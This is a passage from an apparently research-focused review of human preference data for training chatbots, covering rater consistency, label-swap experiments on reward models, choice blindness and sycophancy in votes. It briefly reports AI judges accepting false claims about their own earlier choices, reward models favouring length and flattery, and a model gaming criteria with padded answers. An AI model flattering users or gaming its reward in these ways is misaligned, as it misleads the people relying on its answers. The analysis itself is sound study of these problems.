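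More ambitious attempts to improve the predictions also failed. An AI judge that read both responses and the rater's past reasoning changed accuracy by about a point. Sorting raters into hidden groups with different preferences didn't help. In a third attempt, Prolific showed a language model the raters' choices and asked it to explain them. Prolific then turned the explanations into new measures, such as whether a response committed to a recommendation, and scored the conversations again without revealing the choices. The new measures made the predictions 1.4 points worse. The explanations had sounded convincing only because the model had been shown the choices.

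The limit might mean that raters are inconsistent, or that they respond consistently to something Prolific hasn't measured. Measuring how often raters repeat their choices would help distinguish these explanations. If a rater repeated only 68% of their choices, for example, that inconsistency would limit how well even a perfect predictor of that rater could do.

The extremes are the same two patterns that could produce 68% agreement between raters. If the rater always makes the same choice on 36% of comparisons and tosses a coin on the rest, the best predictor gets the 36% right and half of the rest, which is 68%. If the rater instead has a favourite in every comparison and picks it 80% of the time, a predictor that always names the favourite is right 80% of the time. Every other pattern of inconsistency falls between these two. For a repeat rate $r$ above one half, the accuracy $a$ of the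 best possible predictor satisfies

$$r \le a \le \frac{1 + \sqrt{2r - 1}}{2}$$

as long as the rater chooses between two options and isn't influenced by the first choice when making the second.

If HUMAINE's raters also repeated 68% of their choices, Prolific's 66% accuracy in predicting choices could be close to the best possible or 14 points below it. Allowing for the margin of error on the 68%, the best possible accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 87%. By the same formula, since Prolific can predict 66% of choices, its raters must repeat at least $0.66^2 + 0.34^2 = 55\%$ of them.

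The 68% and the 66% come from different tasks, so the comparison is only an illustration. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared single answers from the same model. In HUMAINE, raters vote after a whole conversation with two different models, which are often closely matched. The 66% also leaves out ties.

Prolific says it needs a repeat study to interpret the limit. As of June 2026 it had planned one but not run it, and no results seem to have appeared since. Prolific would also have to decide what counts as the same comparison. If raters reread their old conversations, they no longer experience the waiting or the give and take. If they hold new conversations with the same models, the responses will differ, so a changed vote may be reasonable.

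### Styles of judging

Prolific distinguishes about 15 patterns in how raters answer HUMAINE's five questions. Raters repeat these patterns 2.7 times as often as they would by chance, but Prolific doesn't know whether they repeat their choices.

This tendency is clear but modest. If a pattern accounts for 5% of all votes, a rater who has shown it once would show it again about 13.5% of the time.

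Prolific also grouped the 2,386 raters who had made at least five comparisons into five types. The largest type, "Selective Reasoners", includes about 40% of them, and "Decisive Sweepers" includes another 27%. Five comparisons is a small sample for describing someone's habits. These raters are also the most active tenth of the total, so they may not judge as the others do.

A rater can have a recurring style without judging carefully. Someone in a hurry who clicks on a single model for all five questions would do so again next time, and would look like a very stable Decisive Sweeper. Prolific's planned repeat study could distinguish this rater from a decisive one with real preferences, who should choose the same model again, while a rater who is just clicking should often choose the other.

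There is some evidence that the styles reflect how people feel about the models. When Prolific asked raters how likely they were to use the winner again, those who had preferred it on every quality gave an average of 4.52 out of 5. Those who had preferred the loser on at least one quality gave 4.27. The gap is small, but a lower score is what one would expect if the second group had really made a trade-off.

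### What unstable votes do to rankings

The average of many votes can be very reliable even when individual votes are unstable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human votes into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.975 when the adverts were labelled and 0.966 when they weren't.

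Random reversals shrink a model's lead without changing which model is ahead, as do careless clicks on the left-hand response. If raters reverse 20% of their votes at random, a 60% share falls to 56%, and researchers need nearly three times as many votes to detect the lead. A high split-half reliability doesn't rule out a bias that most raters share, because that bias would appear in both halves of the data.

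### What unstable votes do to reward models

The closest to a direct test of the effect on training is an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), which also examines whether people notice when someone swaps their choice. Wu took 160,800 of Anthropic's comparisons and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to half of them, picked at random. Wu then trained two reward models on the comparisons, one with 86 million parameters and one with two billion, and had them score 8,552 new pairs that kept their original labels.

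Wu measured the reward margin, the average gap between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the margin for the smaller model, and swapping about 33% halved it for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response got the higher reward, changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped and was still above 61% with 30% swapped.

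The Bradley-Terry model explains most of this. If raters prefer one response 90% of the time, the right difference in rewards is $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. If 20% of the labels are then swapped, that response wins only $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$ of the time, and the right difference falls to $\ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$. The difference is less than half as large, but the same response still gets the higher reward.

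Swapped labels do harm when they change which response in a pair the reward model scores higher. Smaller margins alone do not, because if all the gaps shrank in proportion, the responses would stay in the same order. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ordered about 11% of pairs differently from its counterpart trained on the original labels, and with 30% swapped, about 20%. Accuracy changes little because some of these reversals correct earlier mistakes. The reward models also came to rely more on length, with the correlation between a response's length and its reward rising from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of labels were swapped.

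To see how this would affect a language model's output, Wu had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The more labels had been swapped, the less their picks improved on a random choice, and with half the labels swapped there was no improvement at all. Yet every reward model gave its own picks higher and higher scores as it had more responses to choose from. A developer who looked only at those scores would think the process was working. (A reward model trained on the original labels judged the picks, so the test doesn't show what people would have thought of them.)

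Wu's thresholds measure how much added noise halves the margin, because Wu swapped labels in Anthropic's data, which already contained whatever inconsistency its raters had. The experiment therefore doesn't support Wu's suggestion that real data may be close to the point where the margin halves. A rater who picks their favourite 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, produces 20% unstable labels. That figure is between Wu's two thresholds, but it can't be compared with them because it includes the inconsistency that the thresholds leave out.

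The swaps did far more damage when they were concentrated on close pairs. Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins and, separately, on the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. Reversing the close pairs changed the smaller model's preferences on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the clear ones.

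This matters because raters are probably least consistent on close pairs, as the results for slight preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest. It supports leaving slight preferences out of training or collecting several votes on each. But Wu's test is harsher than real rater inconsistency, because it reversed every label in the closest 30% of pairs. Raters who chose at random on those pairs would reverse only about half of the labels, or 15% of the total, so the labels on close pairs wouldn't consistently favor the wrong response.

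## What raters' written justifications show

A vote records which response a rater preferred but not why, so many studies also ask raters to justify their choice in writing. A developer who learns that raters liked a model's page on savings for its advice, not its friendly opening, knows to keep the advice. Justifications are useful to the extent that raters know why they chose a response and report their reasons honestly.

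### Ways of asking

Studies differ in what they ask raters to explain. Two of the collections in the table, *HelpSteer2-Preference* and its larger successor *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), come from Nvidia. CoVal is OpenAI's collection of criteria for good responses.

| Collection | What raters explain | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, comment | The whole conversation | Free text, 29 words on average |
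| PRISM, list | Why they preferred the winner of the first round | A slider for each ready-made reason |
| Community Alignment | One choice among four responses | Free text, for 44% of comparisons |
| HelpSteer2 | One choice between two responses | Required text, 483 characters on average |
| HelpSteer3 | One choice between two responses | Required text of 10–50 words, 215 characters on average |
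| CoVal | What a response to this prompt should do or avoid | Scores for six ready-made criteria, plus any the rater adds |

Raters who comment on a whole conversation can raise problems that no comparison would reveal. One PRISM rater complained that "it was missing asking me questions, a conversation is a back and forth". But raters wrote their comments after at least one more round with the model they had picked, so a comment may have little to do with why they picked it.

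Kirk and colleagues asked about the choice separately. Raters used a slider from "Very unimportant" to "Very important" to rate statements such as "I chose this response because it was well-written", or marked a statement as not applicable. A list is quick to fill in and easy to analyse, but it suggests reasons raters might not have thought of and leaves out others.

Before the conversations, the same raters had said how important each quality was to them in general. These earlier answers only weakly predicted the reasons they later gave for their choices. Someone may value safety but never have a conversation in which it matters, or may overestimate how much they care about it.

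The reasons corresponded much more closely to raters' scores for the model's performance. Raters who said a model wrote well also tended to say they chose it for its writing. Kirk and colleagues calculated these correlations from each person's average over all their conversations, so part of the match could come from some people setting every slider higher than others do. Safety was the exception, as scores for it correlated only weakly with calling it a reason for the choice.

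Each justification in Community Alignment explains a particular choice, as in "I preferred Response D for its measured advice". Zhang, Milli and colleagues expect such reasons to be more useful for training than comments on a whole conversation. They also told raters to consider only their own opinion, so the reasons should be more personal than those of raters who follow a rubric.

Nvidia's raters followed a rubric. For HelpSteer2 they could phrase their reasons more or less freely, but for HelpSteer3 they had to open with a set sentence such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2" and avoid lists, vague statements and phrases like "I think that". These rules make the text easier for software to process, but they also exclude sincere answers such as "I just liked this one more".

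### What raters mention

*HelpSteer2-Preference* has the most detailed count of raters' reasons. The researchers gave a language model 6,618 justifications and asked it, for each of 24 qualities, whether the justification discussed that quality. They then sorted the qualities into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Justifications that mention the group |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the qualities raters had to score | Informative, relevant, truthful, well written, concise | 90.1% |
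| Style | Friendly, engaging, funny, persuasive | 5.9% |
| Sycophancy | Agrees with the user, copies the user's way of writing | 1.4% |

The researchers conclude that their guidance worked and that raters concentrated on substance, but they define substance broadly. Their definition includes being well written (mentioned in 38.0% of justifications), concise (19.7%) and well structured (13.5%), which many people would call style. "Informative" was the most common quality, at 63.7%, while only 16.0% of justifications discussed whether a response was truthful.

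The method of counting also matters. A search for words such as "accurate", "missing" and "wrong" originally found concerns about correctness in 12.9% of the HelpSteer2 justifications. In the later paper, Wang and colleagues report 67.7% for the same collection and word list. The older figure is probably a mistake or a count of something else, because the newer one is far closer to the language model's estimate of 61.4%.

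Nvidia's guidelines could have produced much of this pattern. Nvidia told HelpSteer2's raters to judge whether a response followed instructions, then whether it was correct, then its formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter response if two were otherwise tied. Raters had also just scored both responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so these words were fresh in their minds when they wrote their justifications.

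HelpSteer3 provides some evidence that guidelines influence what raters write. Words about length and detail appear in 38.0% of the justifications for programming tasks and 31.3% of those for general tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to an instruction, given only to the programming raters, to check whether the code had enough explanatory comments. But they didn't test this by giving some raters the same tasks without the instruction, and programmers may care more about detail anyway.

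PRISM gave raters no guidelines on what makes a good response, yet they used "helpful", "informative" and "factual" more than almost any other adjective in their comments. The researchers may still have suggested these words. Before the conversations, raters scored how important it was that a model "produces factual and informative responses", and they rated related statements again just before writing each comment.

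The justifications may still be true. Guidelines are supposed to change how raters choose, so a rater who writes that a response was more accurate may really have picked it for that reason. Justifications are most doubtful when they concern influences that people don't notice or don't like to admit. Hardly anyone would write that they chose a response because it flattered them, so the 1.4% is weak evidence that flattery had no effect, especially since Prolific found a small effect of sycophancy in HUMAINE by analysing votes instead of explanations.

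Counting the topics that raters mention, such as length, also doesn't show whether they meant them as praise or criticism. In HUMAINE, Prolific found that for models that write in depth, the same trait was often both the most praised and the most criticised. Some raters called these models "more thorough", while others complained of "walls of text". Some chose a model while describing its answers as "a thesis every time".

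### Swapping the choice

Psychologists have long doubted that people can report why they chose something. Wu recounts two of the best-known experiments. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences in quality that didn't exist.

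In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave confident reasons for a choice they had never made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

Wu repeated the experiment with chatbot responses. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short responses from Anthropic's data. After they chose, they saw a single response on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and were asked to justify the choice. In four of the 20 comparisons, the response shown was the one they had rejected. Raters objected to 18 of these 200 swaps, leaving 91% unchallenged.

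One rater compared answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the response that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other response, which wrongly said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the rater praised its "specific and accurate information".

This example is striking but not typical. Wu had language models compare each justification with both responses, and then checked the results by hand:

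| What the justification contained | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details from the response the rater had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the response swapped in | 42 | 21.0% |
| Only general remarks, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

Raters gave reasons based on the wrong response in only about a fifth of the swaps. When they missed a swap but wrote something specific, the justification fitted their real choice 62% of the time (69 of 111 cases). These raters may have missed the swap because they remembered what they liked and wrote it down without properly reading the page. Wu treats these cases as a kind of implicit memory, which is compatible with this explanation.

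The classification is somewhat uncertain because two responses to the same question often share content. When a second set of language models reviewed the cases attributed to the wrong response, Wu moved 13 of them to other categories.

Some raters also noticed the swaps without saying so at the time. Eleven of the 50 objected to at least one swap, and nine others never objected but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. In total, 40% showed some awareness, although asking whether anything was odd can itself make people suspicious.

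The experiment's design made the swaps easy to miss or let pass. The page didn't show the two responses side by side or indicate whether the displayed one had been A or B. Raters also had little reason to suspect that the software would misreport what they had clicked. A rater who had doubts might have assumed that they had clicked the wrong button, or kept quiet to avoid a dispute with the person paying them.

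Many of the pairs were probably close, too, since raters agreed with the original labels in Anthropic's data only 56.1% of the time, barely better than chance. Wu's raters didn't say how strong each preference was, so the experiment can't show whether people would also miss a swap when they strongly preferred one response.

A rater who misses a swap may still have had a preference. To test this, Wu could have shown raters the swapped pairs again at the end. If most raters had returned to their original choice, that would show they had a preference and merely failed to notice the swap. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swaps influenced later choices between faces and even voting intentions, so some raters might well have switched to the response they had originally rejected.

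Wu argues that raters who notice a swap and stay silent corrupt the training data as much as those who don't notice. This would be a problem if annotation software often recorded the wrong vote, but in an ordinary study nobody swaps anything, and the software stores the vote before the rater explains it. The experiment is therefore a much better reason to distrust raters' justifications than their votes.

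Replacing human raters with AI judges would not easily solve the problem. Wu falsely told 15 language models, most of them now old, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Unlike Wu's human raters, a model can reread its earlier answer. When that answer contained a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but said that the other response was much better, models typically gave in about 91% of the time.

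### Whether reasons predict other choices

A justification that describes something raters care about should help predict their later choices better than one invented to explain a single choice. Among tests of this whose criteria came partly from raters, OpenAI's CoVal is the most direct.

Hitzig and colleagues had about 1,000 people from 19 countries rank four responses to prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. The raters then scored six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write and score their own. After the researchers removed unusable entries, 986 prompts remained, with about 15 criteria each.

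To score a new response, a language model checks which criteria it satisfies. Each satisfied criterion then adds its weight to the score. If $\bar{s}$ is the criterion's average score and $n$ the number of people who scored it, the weight is

$$w = \bar{s} \times n^{1/4}$$

A criterion that 16 people score at 8 on average has a weight of 16, while one that only its author scored, also at 8, has a weight of 8. Because of the fourth root, the group has twice the individual's influence instead of 16 times. Finally, the researchers divide the total by the highest score a response could get.

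In the follow-up study described earlier, these scores predicted a little over 60% of individual choices and matched the crowd's average order on about 75% of pairs. Accuracy on individual choices was similar for the 297 newcomers, who had not helped write the criteria. The criteria therefore reflect some of what people in general want from a response, not just the tastes of the people who wrote them. Predictions were more accurate when the two scores were further apart.

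The 75% probably makes the criteria look better than they are, because of how the researchers chose the responses. People ranked three versions of an answer: the original favourite, a rewrite that used some of the criteria, and a rewrite meant to be generally more helpful and clear. Two of the three pairs therefore compared a rewrite with the original. If people preferred both rewrites to the original, any score that favoured rewrites would correctly predict those two pairs and half of the remaining ones, or 83% overall, even if it captured none of people's reasons.

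The scores matched the crowd's order on only 61% of pairs among the four original responses, even though the raters had written their criteria after reading those responses. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two figures are hard to compare because the sets of responses differed. It would also be useful to test how well response length alone, or an AI judge without the criteria, predicts the same rankings.

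HUMAINE's results are less encouraging, but they are weak evidence about raters' own justifications, because a language model wrote the explanations that failed to improve Prolific's predictions. Their failure shows how easily a model can invent a plausible reason for a known result, but it doesn't show that people do the same.

Prolific came closer to testing raters' own reasons when it gave an AI judge a rater's written comments on earlier comparisons. The comments made little difference. But HUMAINE's raters choose their own topics, and someone's reason for preferring one recipe may not help much in predicting which pension advice they would like.

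Criteria can be useful even when they predict choices poorly, because people can inspect and dispute them. In one of CoVal's invented prompts, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. A GPT-5 model that reasons before answering met all four main criteria, while the chat version missed two: encouraging the parent to express unconditional love, and providing conversation starters with a short script. A vote would show only which response people preferred. With the criteria, a developer who thinks the script matters but expressing love is the family's own business can remove the criterion about love and see whether the result changes.

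The raters' criteria often conflict. On basic income, some raters wanted arguments on both sides and others wanted a clear position. OpenAI's shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, which simplifies scoring but favours the majority's views.

### Whether explaining changes the choice

Asking raters for a reason might make them more careful, or it might push them towards whichever choice is easiest to explain. Evidence supports both possibilities, but most of it comes from other kinds of judgement.

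In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell and colleagues had MTurk workers judge how relevant web pages were to a search and support each judgement with an extract from the page. Across about 10,000 judgements, experienced workers took almost no extra time and their judgements became more reliable. Having to find an extract forces people to look at the page and gives researchers something to check.

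Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found the opposite for taste in *Thinking Too Much* (1991). Students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. Those who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with a panel of experts (average correlation 0.55), while those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed much less (0.11). Wilson and Schooler argue that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words, then change their opinion to fit them.

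The two results are compatible, because raters can find the evidence for relevance in the text, while much of what makes a jam pleasant is hard to describe. Chatbot comparisons involve both kinds of judgment. A rater who has to explain a choice between two tax calculations may check the figures and choose better. A rater comparing two replies to a bereaved friend may start to favour the one with more suggestions, because "it gives more advice" is easier to write than "it sounded kinder".

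Song and colleagues found high agreement when translators marked errors side by side, which also suggests that pointing to evidence helps. But marking errors is more specific than writing a general free-text justification, so the result may not apply there.

The timing of the request for reasons probably matters. The students wrote their reasons before rating the jams. In Wu's experiment, raters chose first and explained afterwards, so an explanation couldn't change the choice it explained. It could still affect later choices, because raters who expect to explain themselves may start choosing what is easy to defend. Wu also notes that the request could have affected how many swaps people noticed, either by making them read more closely or by making them feel they had to write something regardless.

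Nvidia's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets can't show whether giving written reasons affects how much raters agree, because no group chose without giving reasons. The published agreement is high, with a weighted kappa of 0.878 for HelpSteer2 and 0.890 for HelpSteer3, but Nvidia calculated both after keeping only the three most similar ratings for each pair of responses and dropping pairs with large disagreements. Before this filtering, HelpSteer2's kappa was 0.489.

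Researchers could test directly whether giving a reason changes how people vote by asking a random half of HUMAINE's raters for one before they vote. They could then compare the two groups' tie rates, how often they prefer long responses and how often they repeat their choices. A higher repeat rate alone wouldn't prove that raters' judgement had improved, because people may repeat a choice when they remember the reason they gave for it.

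### Training on reasons

In principle, a model could learn more from a rater's justification than from the vote alone. If a rater prefers a long answer because it corrects a mistake, a reward model trained only on the vote might learn that long answers are better. Including the justification in training could prevent this error.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* tested the idea with raters' own words by training versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to compare two responses. One version learned to write a justification before naming the better response, while another learned only to name it. The table shows how often each version picked the right response on the four parts of RewardBench.

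| Part of the test | Trained on choices alone | Trained on justifications and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Difficult chat | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Safety | 93.1% | 90.9% |
| Reasoning (maths and code) | 90.9% | 84.9% |
| Average | 90.0% | 88.1% |

Training on the justifications made the model worse overall, mainly because it did worse on maths and code. HelpSteer2 was a general collection, so few of its justifications explained why a proof or a program is wrong. The model trained on justifications did slightly better on difficult chat, the part closest to what HelpSteer2's raters judged. Using up to three raters' justifications for each pair instead of one raised its difficult chat score from 71.7% to 82.2%.

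The researchers suspect that a model can work out for itself why one response is better, and that this is more effective than imitating the reasons people write. They caution that the collection was small, at about 6,600 tasks, and that raters wrote in any form they liked, so more structured reasons might work better.

Just and colleagues got more positive results in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (2024). They added reasons for each preference to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They reported that models learned from less data and became less prone to wordiness. But a language model wrote the reasons, so the benefit may come from what that model had already learned about good answers. The results don't show that these reasons matched the raters' own, or that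 the raters' own reasons would help as much.

For HelpSteer3, Nvidia also trained reward models that write an analysis before giving a score. The training rewarded them for predicting the raters' scores and preferences and for using the right format, but not for matching the raters' reasons. The best of these models scored 82.7% on RM-Bench, a harder successor to RewardBench, and 75.1% on JudgeBench, a test for AI judges. Nvidia's best ordinary reward models scored 82.4% and 73.7%. Even this small gain may not come from writing an analysis, because the two kinds of reward model started from different language models. The models that write an analysis also took about 100 times as much computing to train as the ordinary ones.

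Developers could instead train a model to satisfy criteria like CoVal's. Hitzig and colleagues advise caution, because a model could raise its score with long answers that touch on every criterion without addressing any of them properly. Every extra criterion would make this worse. A typical prompt has about 15, and a response that satisfied them all would often be far too long.

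## Whether preferred responses are better responses

Even a careful, repeatable vote can go to the worse response. Suppose the rater with £3,000 votes for model B because its long answer is friendly and thorough. B's answer may misstate the yearly limit on ISA payments, an error the rater has no reason to suspect. Or its facts may all be right, but the rater follows its advice to lock the money away for two years at a better rate and then needs it after six months.

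A vote might reflect which response the rater likes now, which is correct, or which will help the rater later. The vote itself measures what the rater likes, and repeating the comparison would show whether that preference lasts. To test correctness, someone who can check the facts has to judge the same responses without knowing the votes. To test later benefit, researchers have to follow up with the people who received the responses, ideally after assigning the responses at random, because people who choose different advice may also differ in other ways.

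### What wins votes in HUMAINE

HUMAINE's votes show which responses raters liked, and Prolific has tried to work out what they liked about them. It had a language model score 14 features of each conversation, such as how well the response achieved the rater's goal (which Prolific calls substance) and how much it flattered the rater. Prolific then tested whether the response with the higher score tended to win across 49,383 decisive votes.

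It reports the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.28 means that each standard deviation of advantage on a feature multiplies the odds of winning by 1.28. An advantage of one standard deviation would then raise a 50% chance of winning to 56%, and a 70% chance to 75%.

The raw figures can mislead, because models differ in many ways at once. Suppose model C beats model D 60% of the time purely because it is more accurate, and C also happens to flatter more. The more flattering response then wins 60% of these votes, although flattery did nothing. Prolific therefore added the feature to the Bradley-Terry model:

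$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = (s_A - s_B) + \beta x$$

Here $x$ is A's advantage on the feature, in standard deviations, and the odds ratio is $e^{\beta}$. The calculation now tests whether C wins more often than its usual 60% when it flatters more than usual.

| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio, controlling for model strength | Chance of winning an otherwise even match |
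|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | – | 1.31 | 57% |
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Fit with the rater's own situation | – | 1.21 | 55% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Calibration (confidence that fits the evidence) | – | 0.91 | 48% |

The last column uses the odds ratios after the control. Raters don't prefer longer responses to shorter ones, and they slightly prefer overconfident responses to well-calibrated ones. Sycophancy also makes a response more likely to be preferred, though its effect is smaller than that of substance. The two are almost uncorrelated (0.04), so raters reward flattery whether or not the answer is good.

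Prolific calls about 60% of the pooled sycophancy effect an artefact, caused by "weak models that happen to be sycophantic". This explanation seems to get the direction wrong, because weak models lose more often and would pull the pooled figure down if they were the flatterers. Controlling for model strength lowers the figure from 1.33 to 1.12, which means that the models raters prefer must tend to be the more flattering ones in the matches they played. Flattery may be part of why raters prefer them, in which case the control removes some of the effect it is meant to isolate. The same applies to substance, since the control counts a model's consistently better answers as part of its strength. The controlled figures are therefore cautious estimates of how much these features help a model.

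Prolific also compared two kinds of win. In a "taste win", the response that better achieved the rater's goal won without being longer or more flattering. In a "cheap win", the less effective response won while being longer or more flattering. Taste wins outnumbered cheap wins by 2.49 to 1, so raters picked the more effective response in about 71% of the votes in these two groups.

Most votes fell into neither group. Judging by the width of the confidence interval (2.39 to 2.60), the two groups together contain about 10,600 votes, a fifth of the total. The lead of taste wins over cheap wins has also shrunk, from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026. If cheap wins now make up almost 9% of votes, a 6-point lead implies about 1.7 taste wins for every cheap win.

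All these results depend on the language model's scores. Raters chose their own topics, so the model had no answer key to check responses against. Petrova and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 gave 92.6% of the earlier HUMAINE conversations one of the top two marks out of five for goal achievement. A fluent answer with the wrong ISA limit would probably have got one of those marks too. Prolific's analysis is good evidence that raters don't simply vote for length and flattery, but it provides little evidence about whether they vote for correct answers. Random errors in the scores also push odds ratios towards 1, so sycophancy could matter more than its odds ratio of 1.12 suggests if the language model is worse at spotting it than at judging substance.

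### Changing one feature at a time

Prolific could only observe which features correlated with winning. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT-4o rewrite responses to add one feature, such as length, and then rewrite them again to remove it. The resulting pairs differed mainly in that feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The judges were Prolific members, except for vagueness, where the researchers did the judging because the questions were technical.

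People preferred the longer version 33.7% of the time, while reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while AI judges such as GPT-4o preferred it in roughly 75–85% of pairs. People liked lists and headings about as much as the reward models did. Averaged over the five features, the correlation with preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model.

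A developer who finds that a reward model strongly favors long answers therefore can't assume that its raters did too. The problem may come partly from small imbalances in the training data. In a sample of the data behind these reward models, raters chose the response with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one response had it. The researchers suggest that reward models amplify weak patterns like this into strong ones.

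Longer responses were at a greater disadvantage in the experiment than in ordinary conversations, because GPT-4o had to lengthen each response while changing "nothing else", which produces padding. People who reject padding may still want a long answer that contains more information, and Prolific found that raters reward completeness. The even split on sycophancy is also compatible with Prolific's small positive effect, because with 100 pairs the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, too wide to detect a shift from 50% to 53%.

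### Agreeableness in three datasets

Agreement with the user isn't always sycophancy, because the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by having a language model identify the claims in users' messages, judge whether each was valid, and place each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It applied this method to Anthropic's early training data, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment.

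| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Wins for the more agreeable response when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Much of this preference for agreement is harmless. When users made valid factual claims, agreeing was correct, and the gap was about 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Arena's. For inappropriate agreement alone, the gap was only 2.3 points in Anthropic's data, 2.0 on Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. But Arena's voters showed a troubling preference for agreement when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. The gap was 23.4 points on Arena, compared with 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

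The datasets may differ for several reasons. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all four responses, so they were often equally agreeable and raters had little to choose between. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because even when the responses weren't equally agreeable, the more agreeable one won only 52% of the time. Arena usually compares different models, and the researchers didn't control for model strength when they calculated the gaps. If stronger models also agree more, some of Arena's 8.6 points come from model strength rather than agreement, as in HUMAINE's pooled figures.

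It may also matter whose claim it is, because people probably enjoy agreement less when the opinion isn't theirs. Arena's voters ask their own questions, while most Community Alignment conversations opened with a prompt the researchers had prepared. The topics also differ, with about 92% of the examples from Anthropic's data involving factual claims, compared with 59% in Community Alignment, where 37% involved users' views of themselves.

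Bhattacharjee and colleagues put more weight on the raters' role and instructions, and suggest that representative raters and deliberately varied responses may reduce the reward for inappropriate agreement. The datasets differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate either cause, though the suggestion may be right. Meta also produced Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best, and some of the same people worked on both papers. Language is an unlikely cause, since the gap was just as small (0.7 points) among Community Alignment's English conversations.

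The grading is noisy. Two AI graders agreed only 54–61% of the time on which response, if either, was more agreeable. Still, all three graders tested found a positive gap in every dataset, and each found the smallest gap in Community Alignment.

### Mistakes that raters miss

An early experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides errors. The researchers told several language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. One group of Prolific members scored the responses for overall quality, and another marked specific errors. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 responses for each type of error themselves.

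The raters found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more when the response was assertive. They marked more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't show which caused the other, since better answers may also sound more assertive.

Raters also gave little weight to the errors they did find. A refusal to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less. In another test, raters saw a response to an unrelated question. They rightly called it irrelevant but also marked it as less factual, which suggests another halo effect, in which a bad impression influenced their judgement of the facts.

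The study's models are now very old, and its "experts" were the researchers, who knew what to look for. But HUMAINE's odds ratio of 0.91 for calibration is consistent with the study's finding and comes from far newer models. Today's models also make fewer obvious mistakes, so their remaining mistakes are probably harder for raters to notice.

Letting raters check facts helps only if they do it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten domain experts tested systems that answer questions about scholarly papers. Only one deliberately checked whether the citations were correct, and the others found wrong citations by accident, if at all. These experts were looking for errors in their own field, so paid members of the public with a search tool would probably check even less unless the study required it. A better study would require raters to look up one specific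 claim in each response before voting, and compare their votes with those of raters who didn't have to.

### Crowds, experts and benchmarks

The gap between crowds and experts has been easiest to measure in emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 respond to Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Responses written as a friend were more likely to endorse the poster's account of who was to blame, and those written as a therapist were more likely to offer another way of seeing things.

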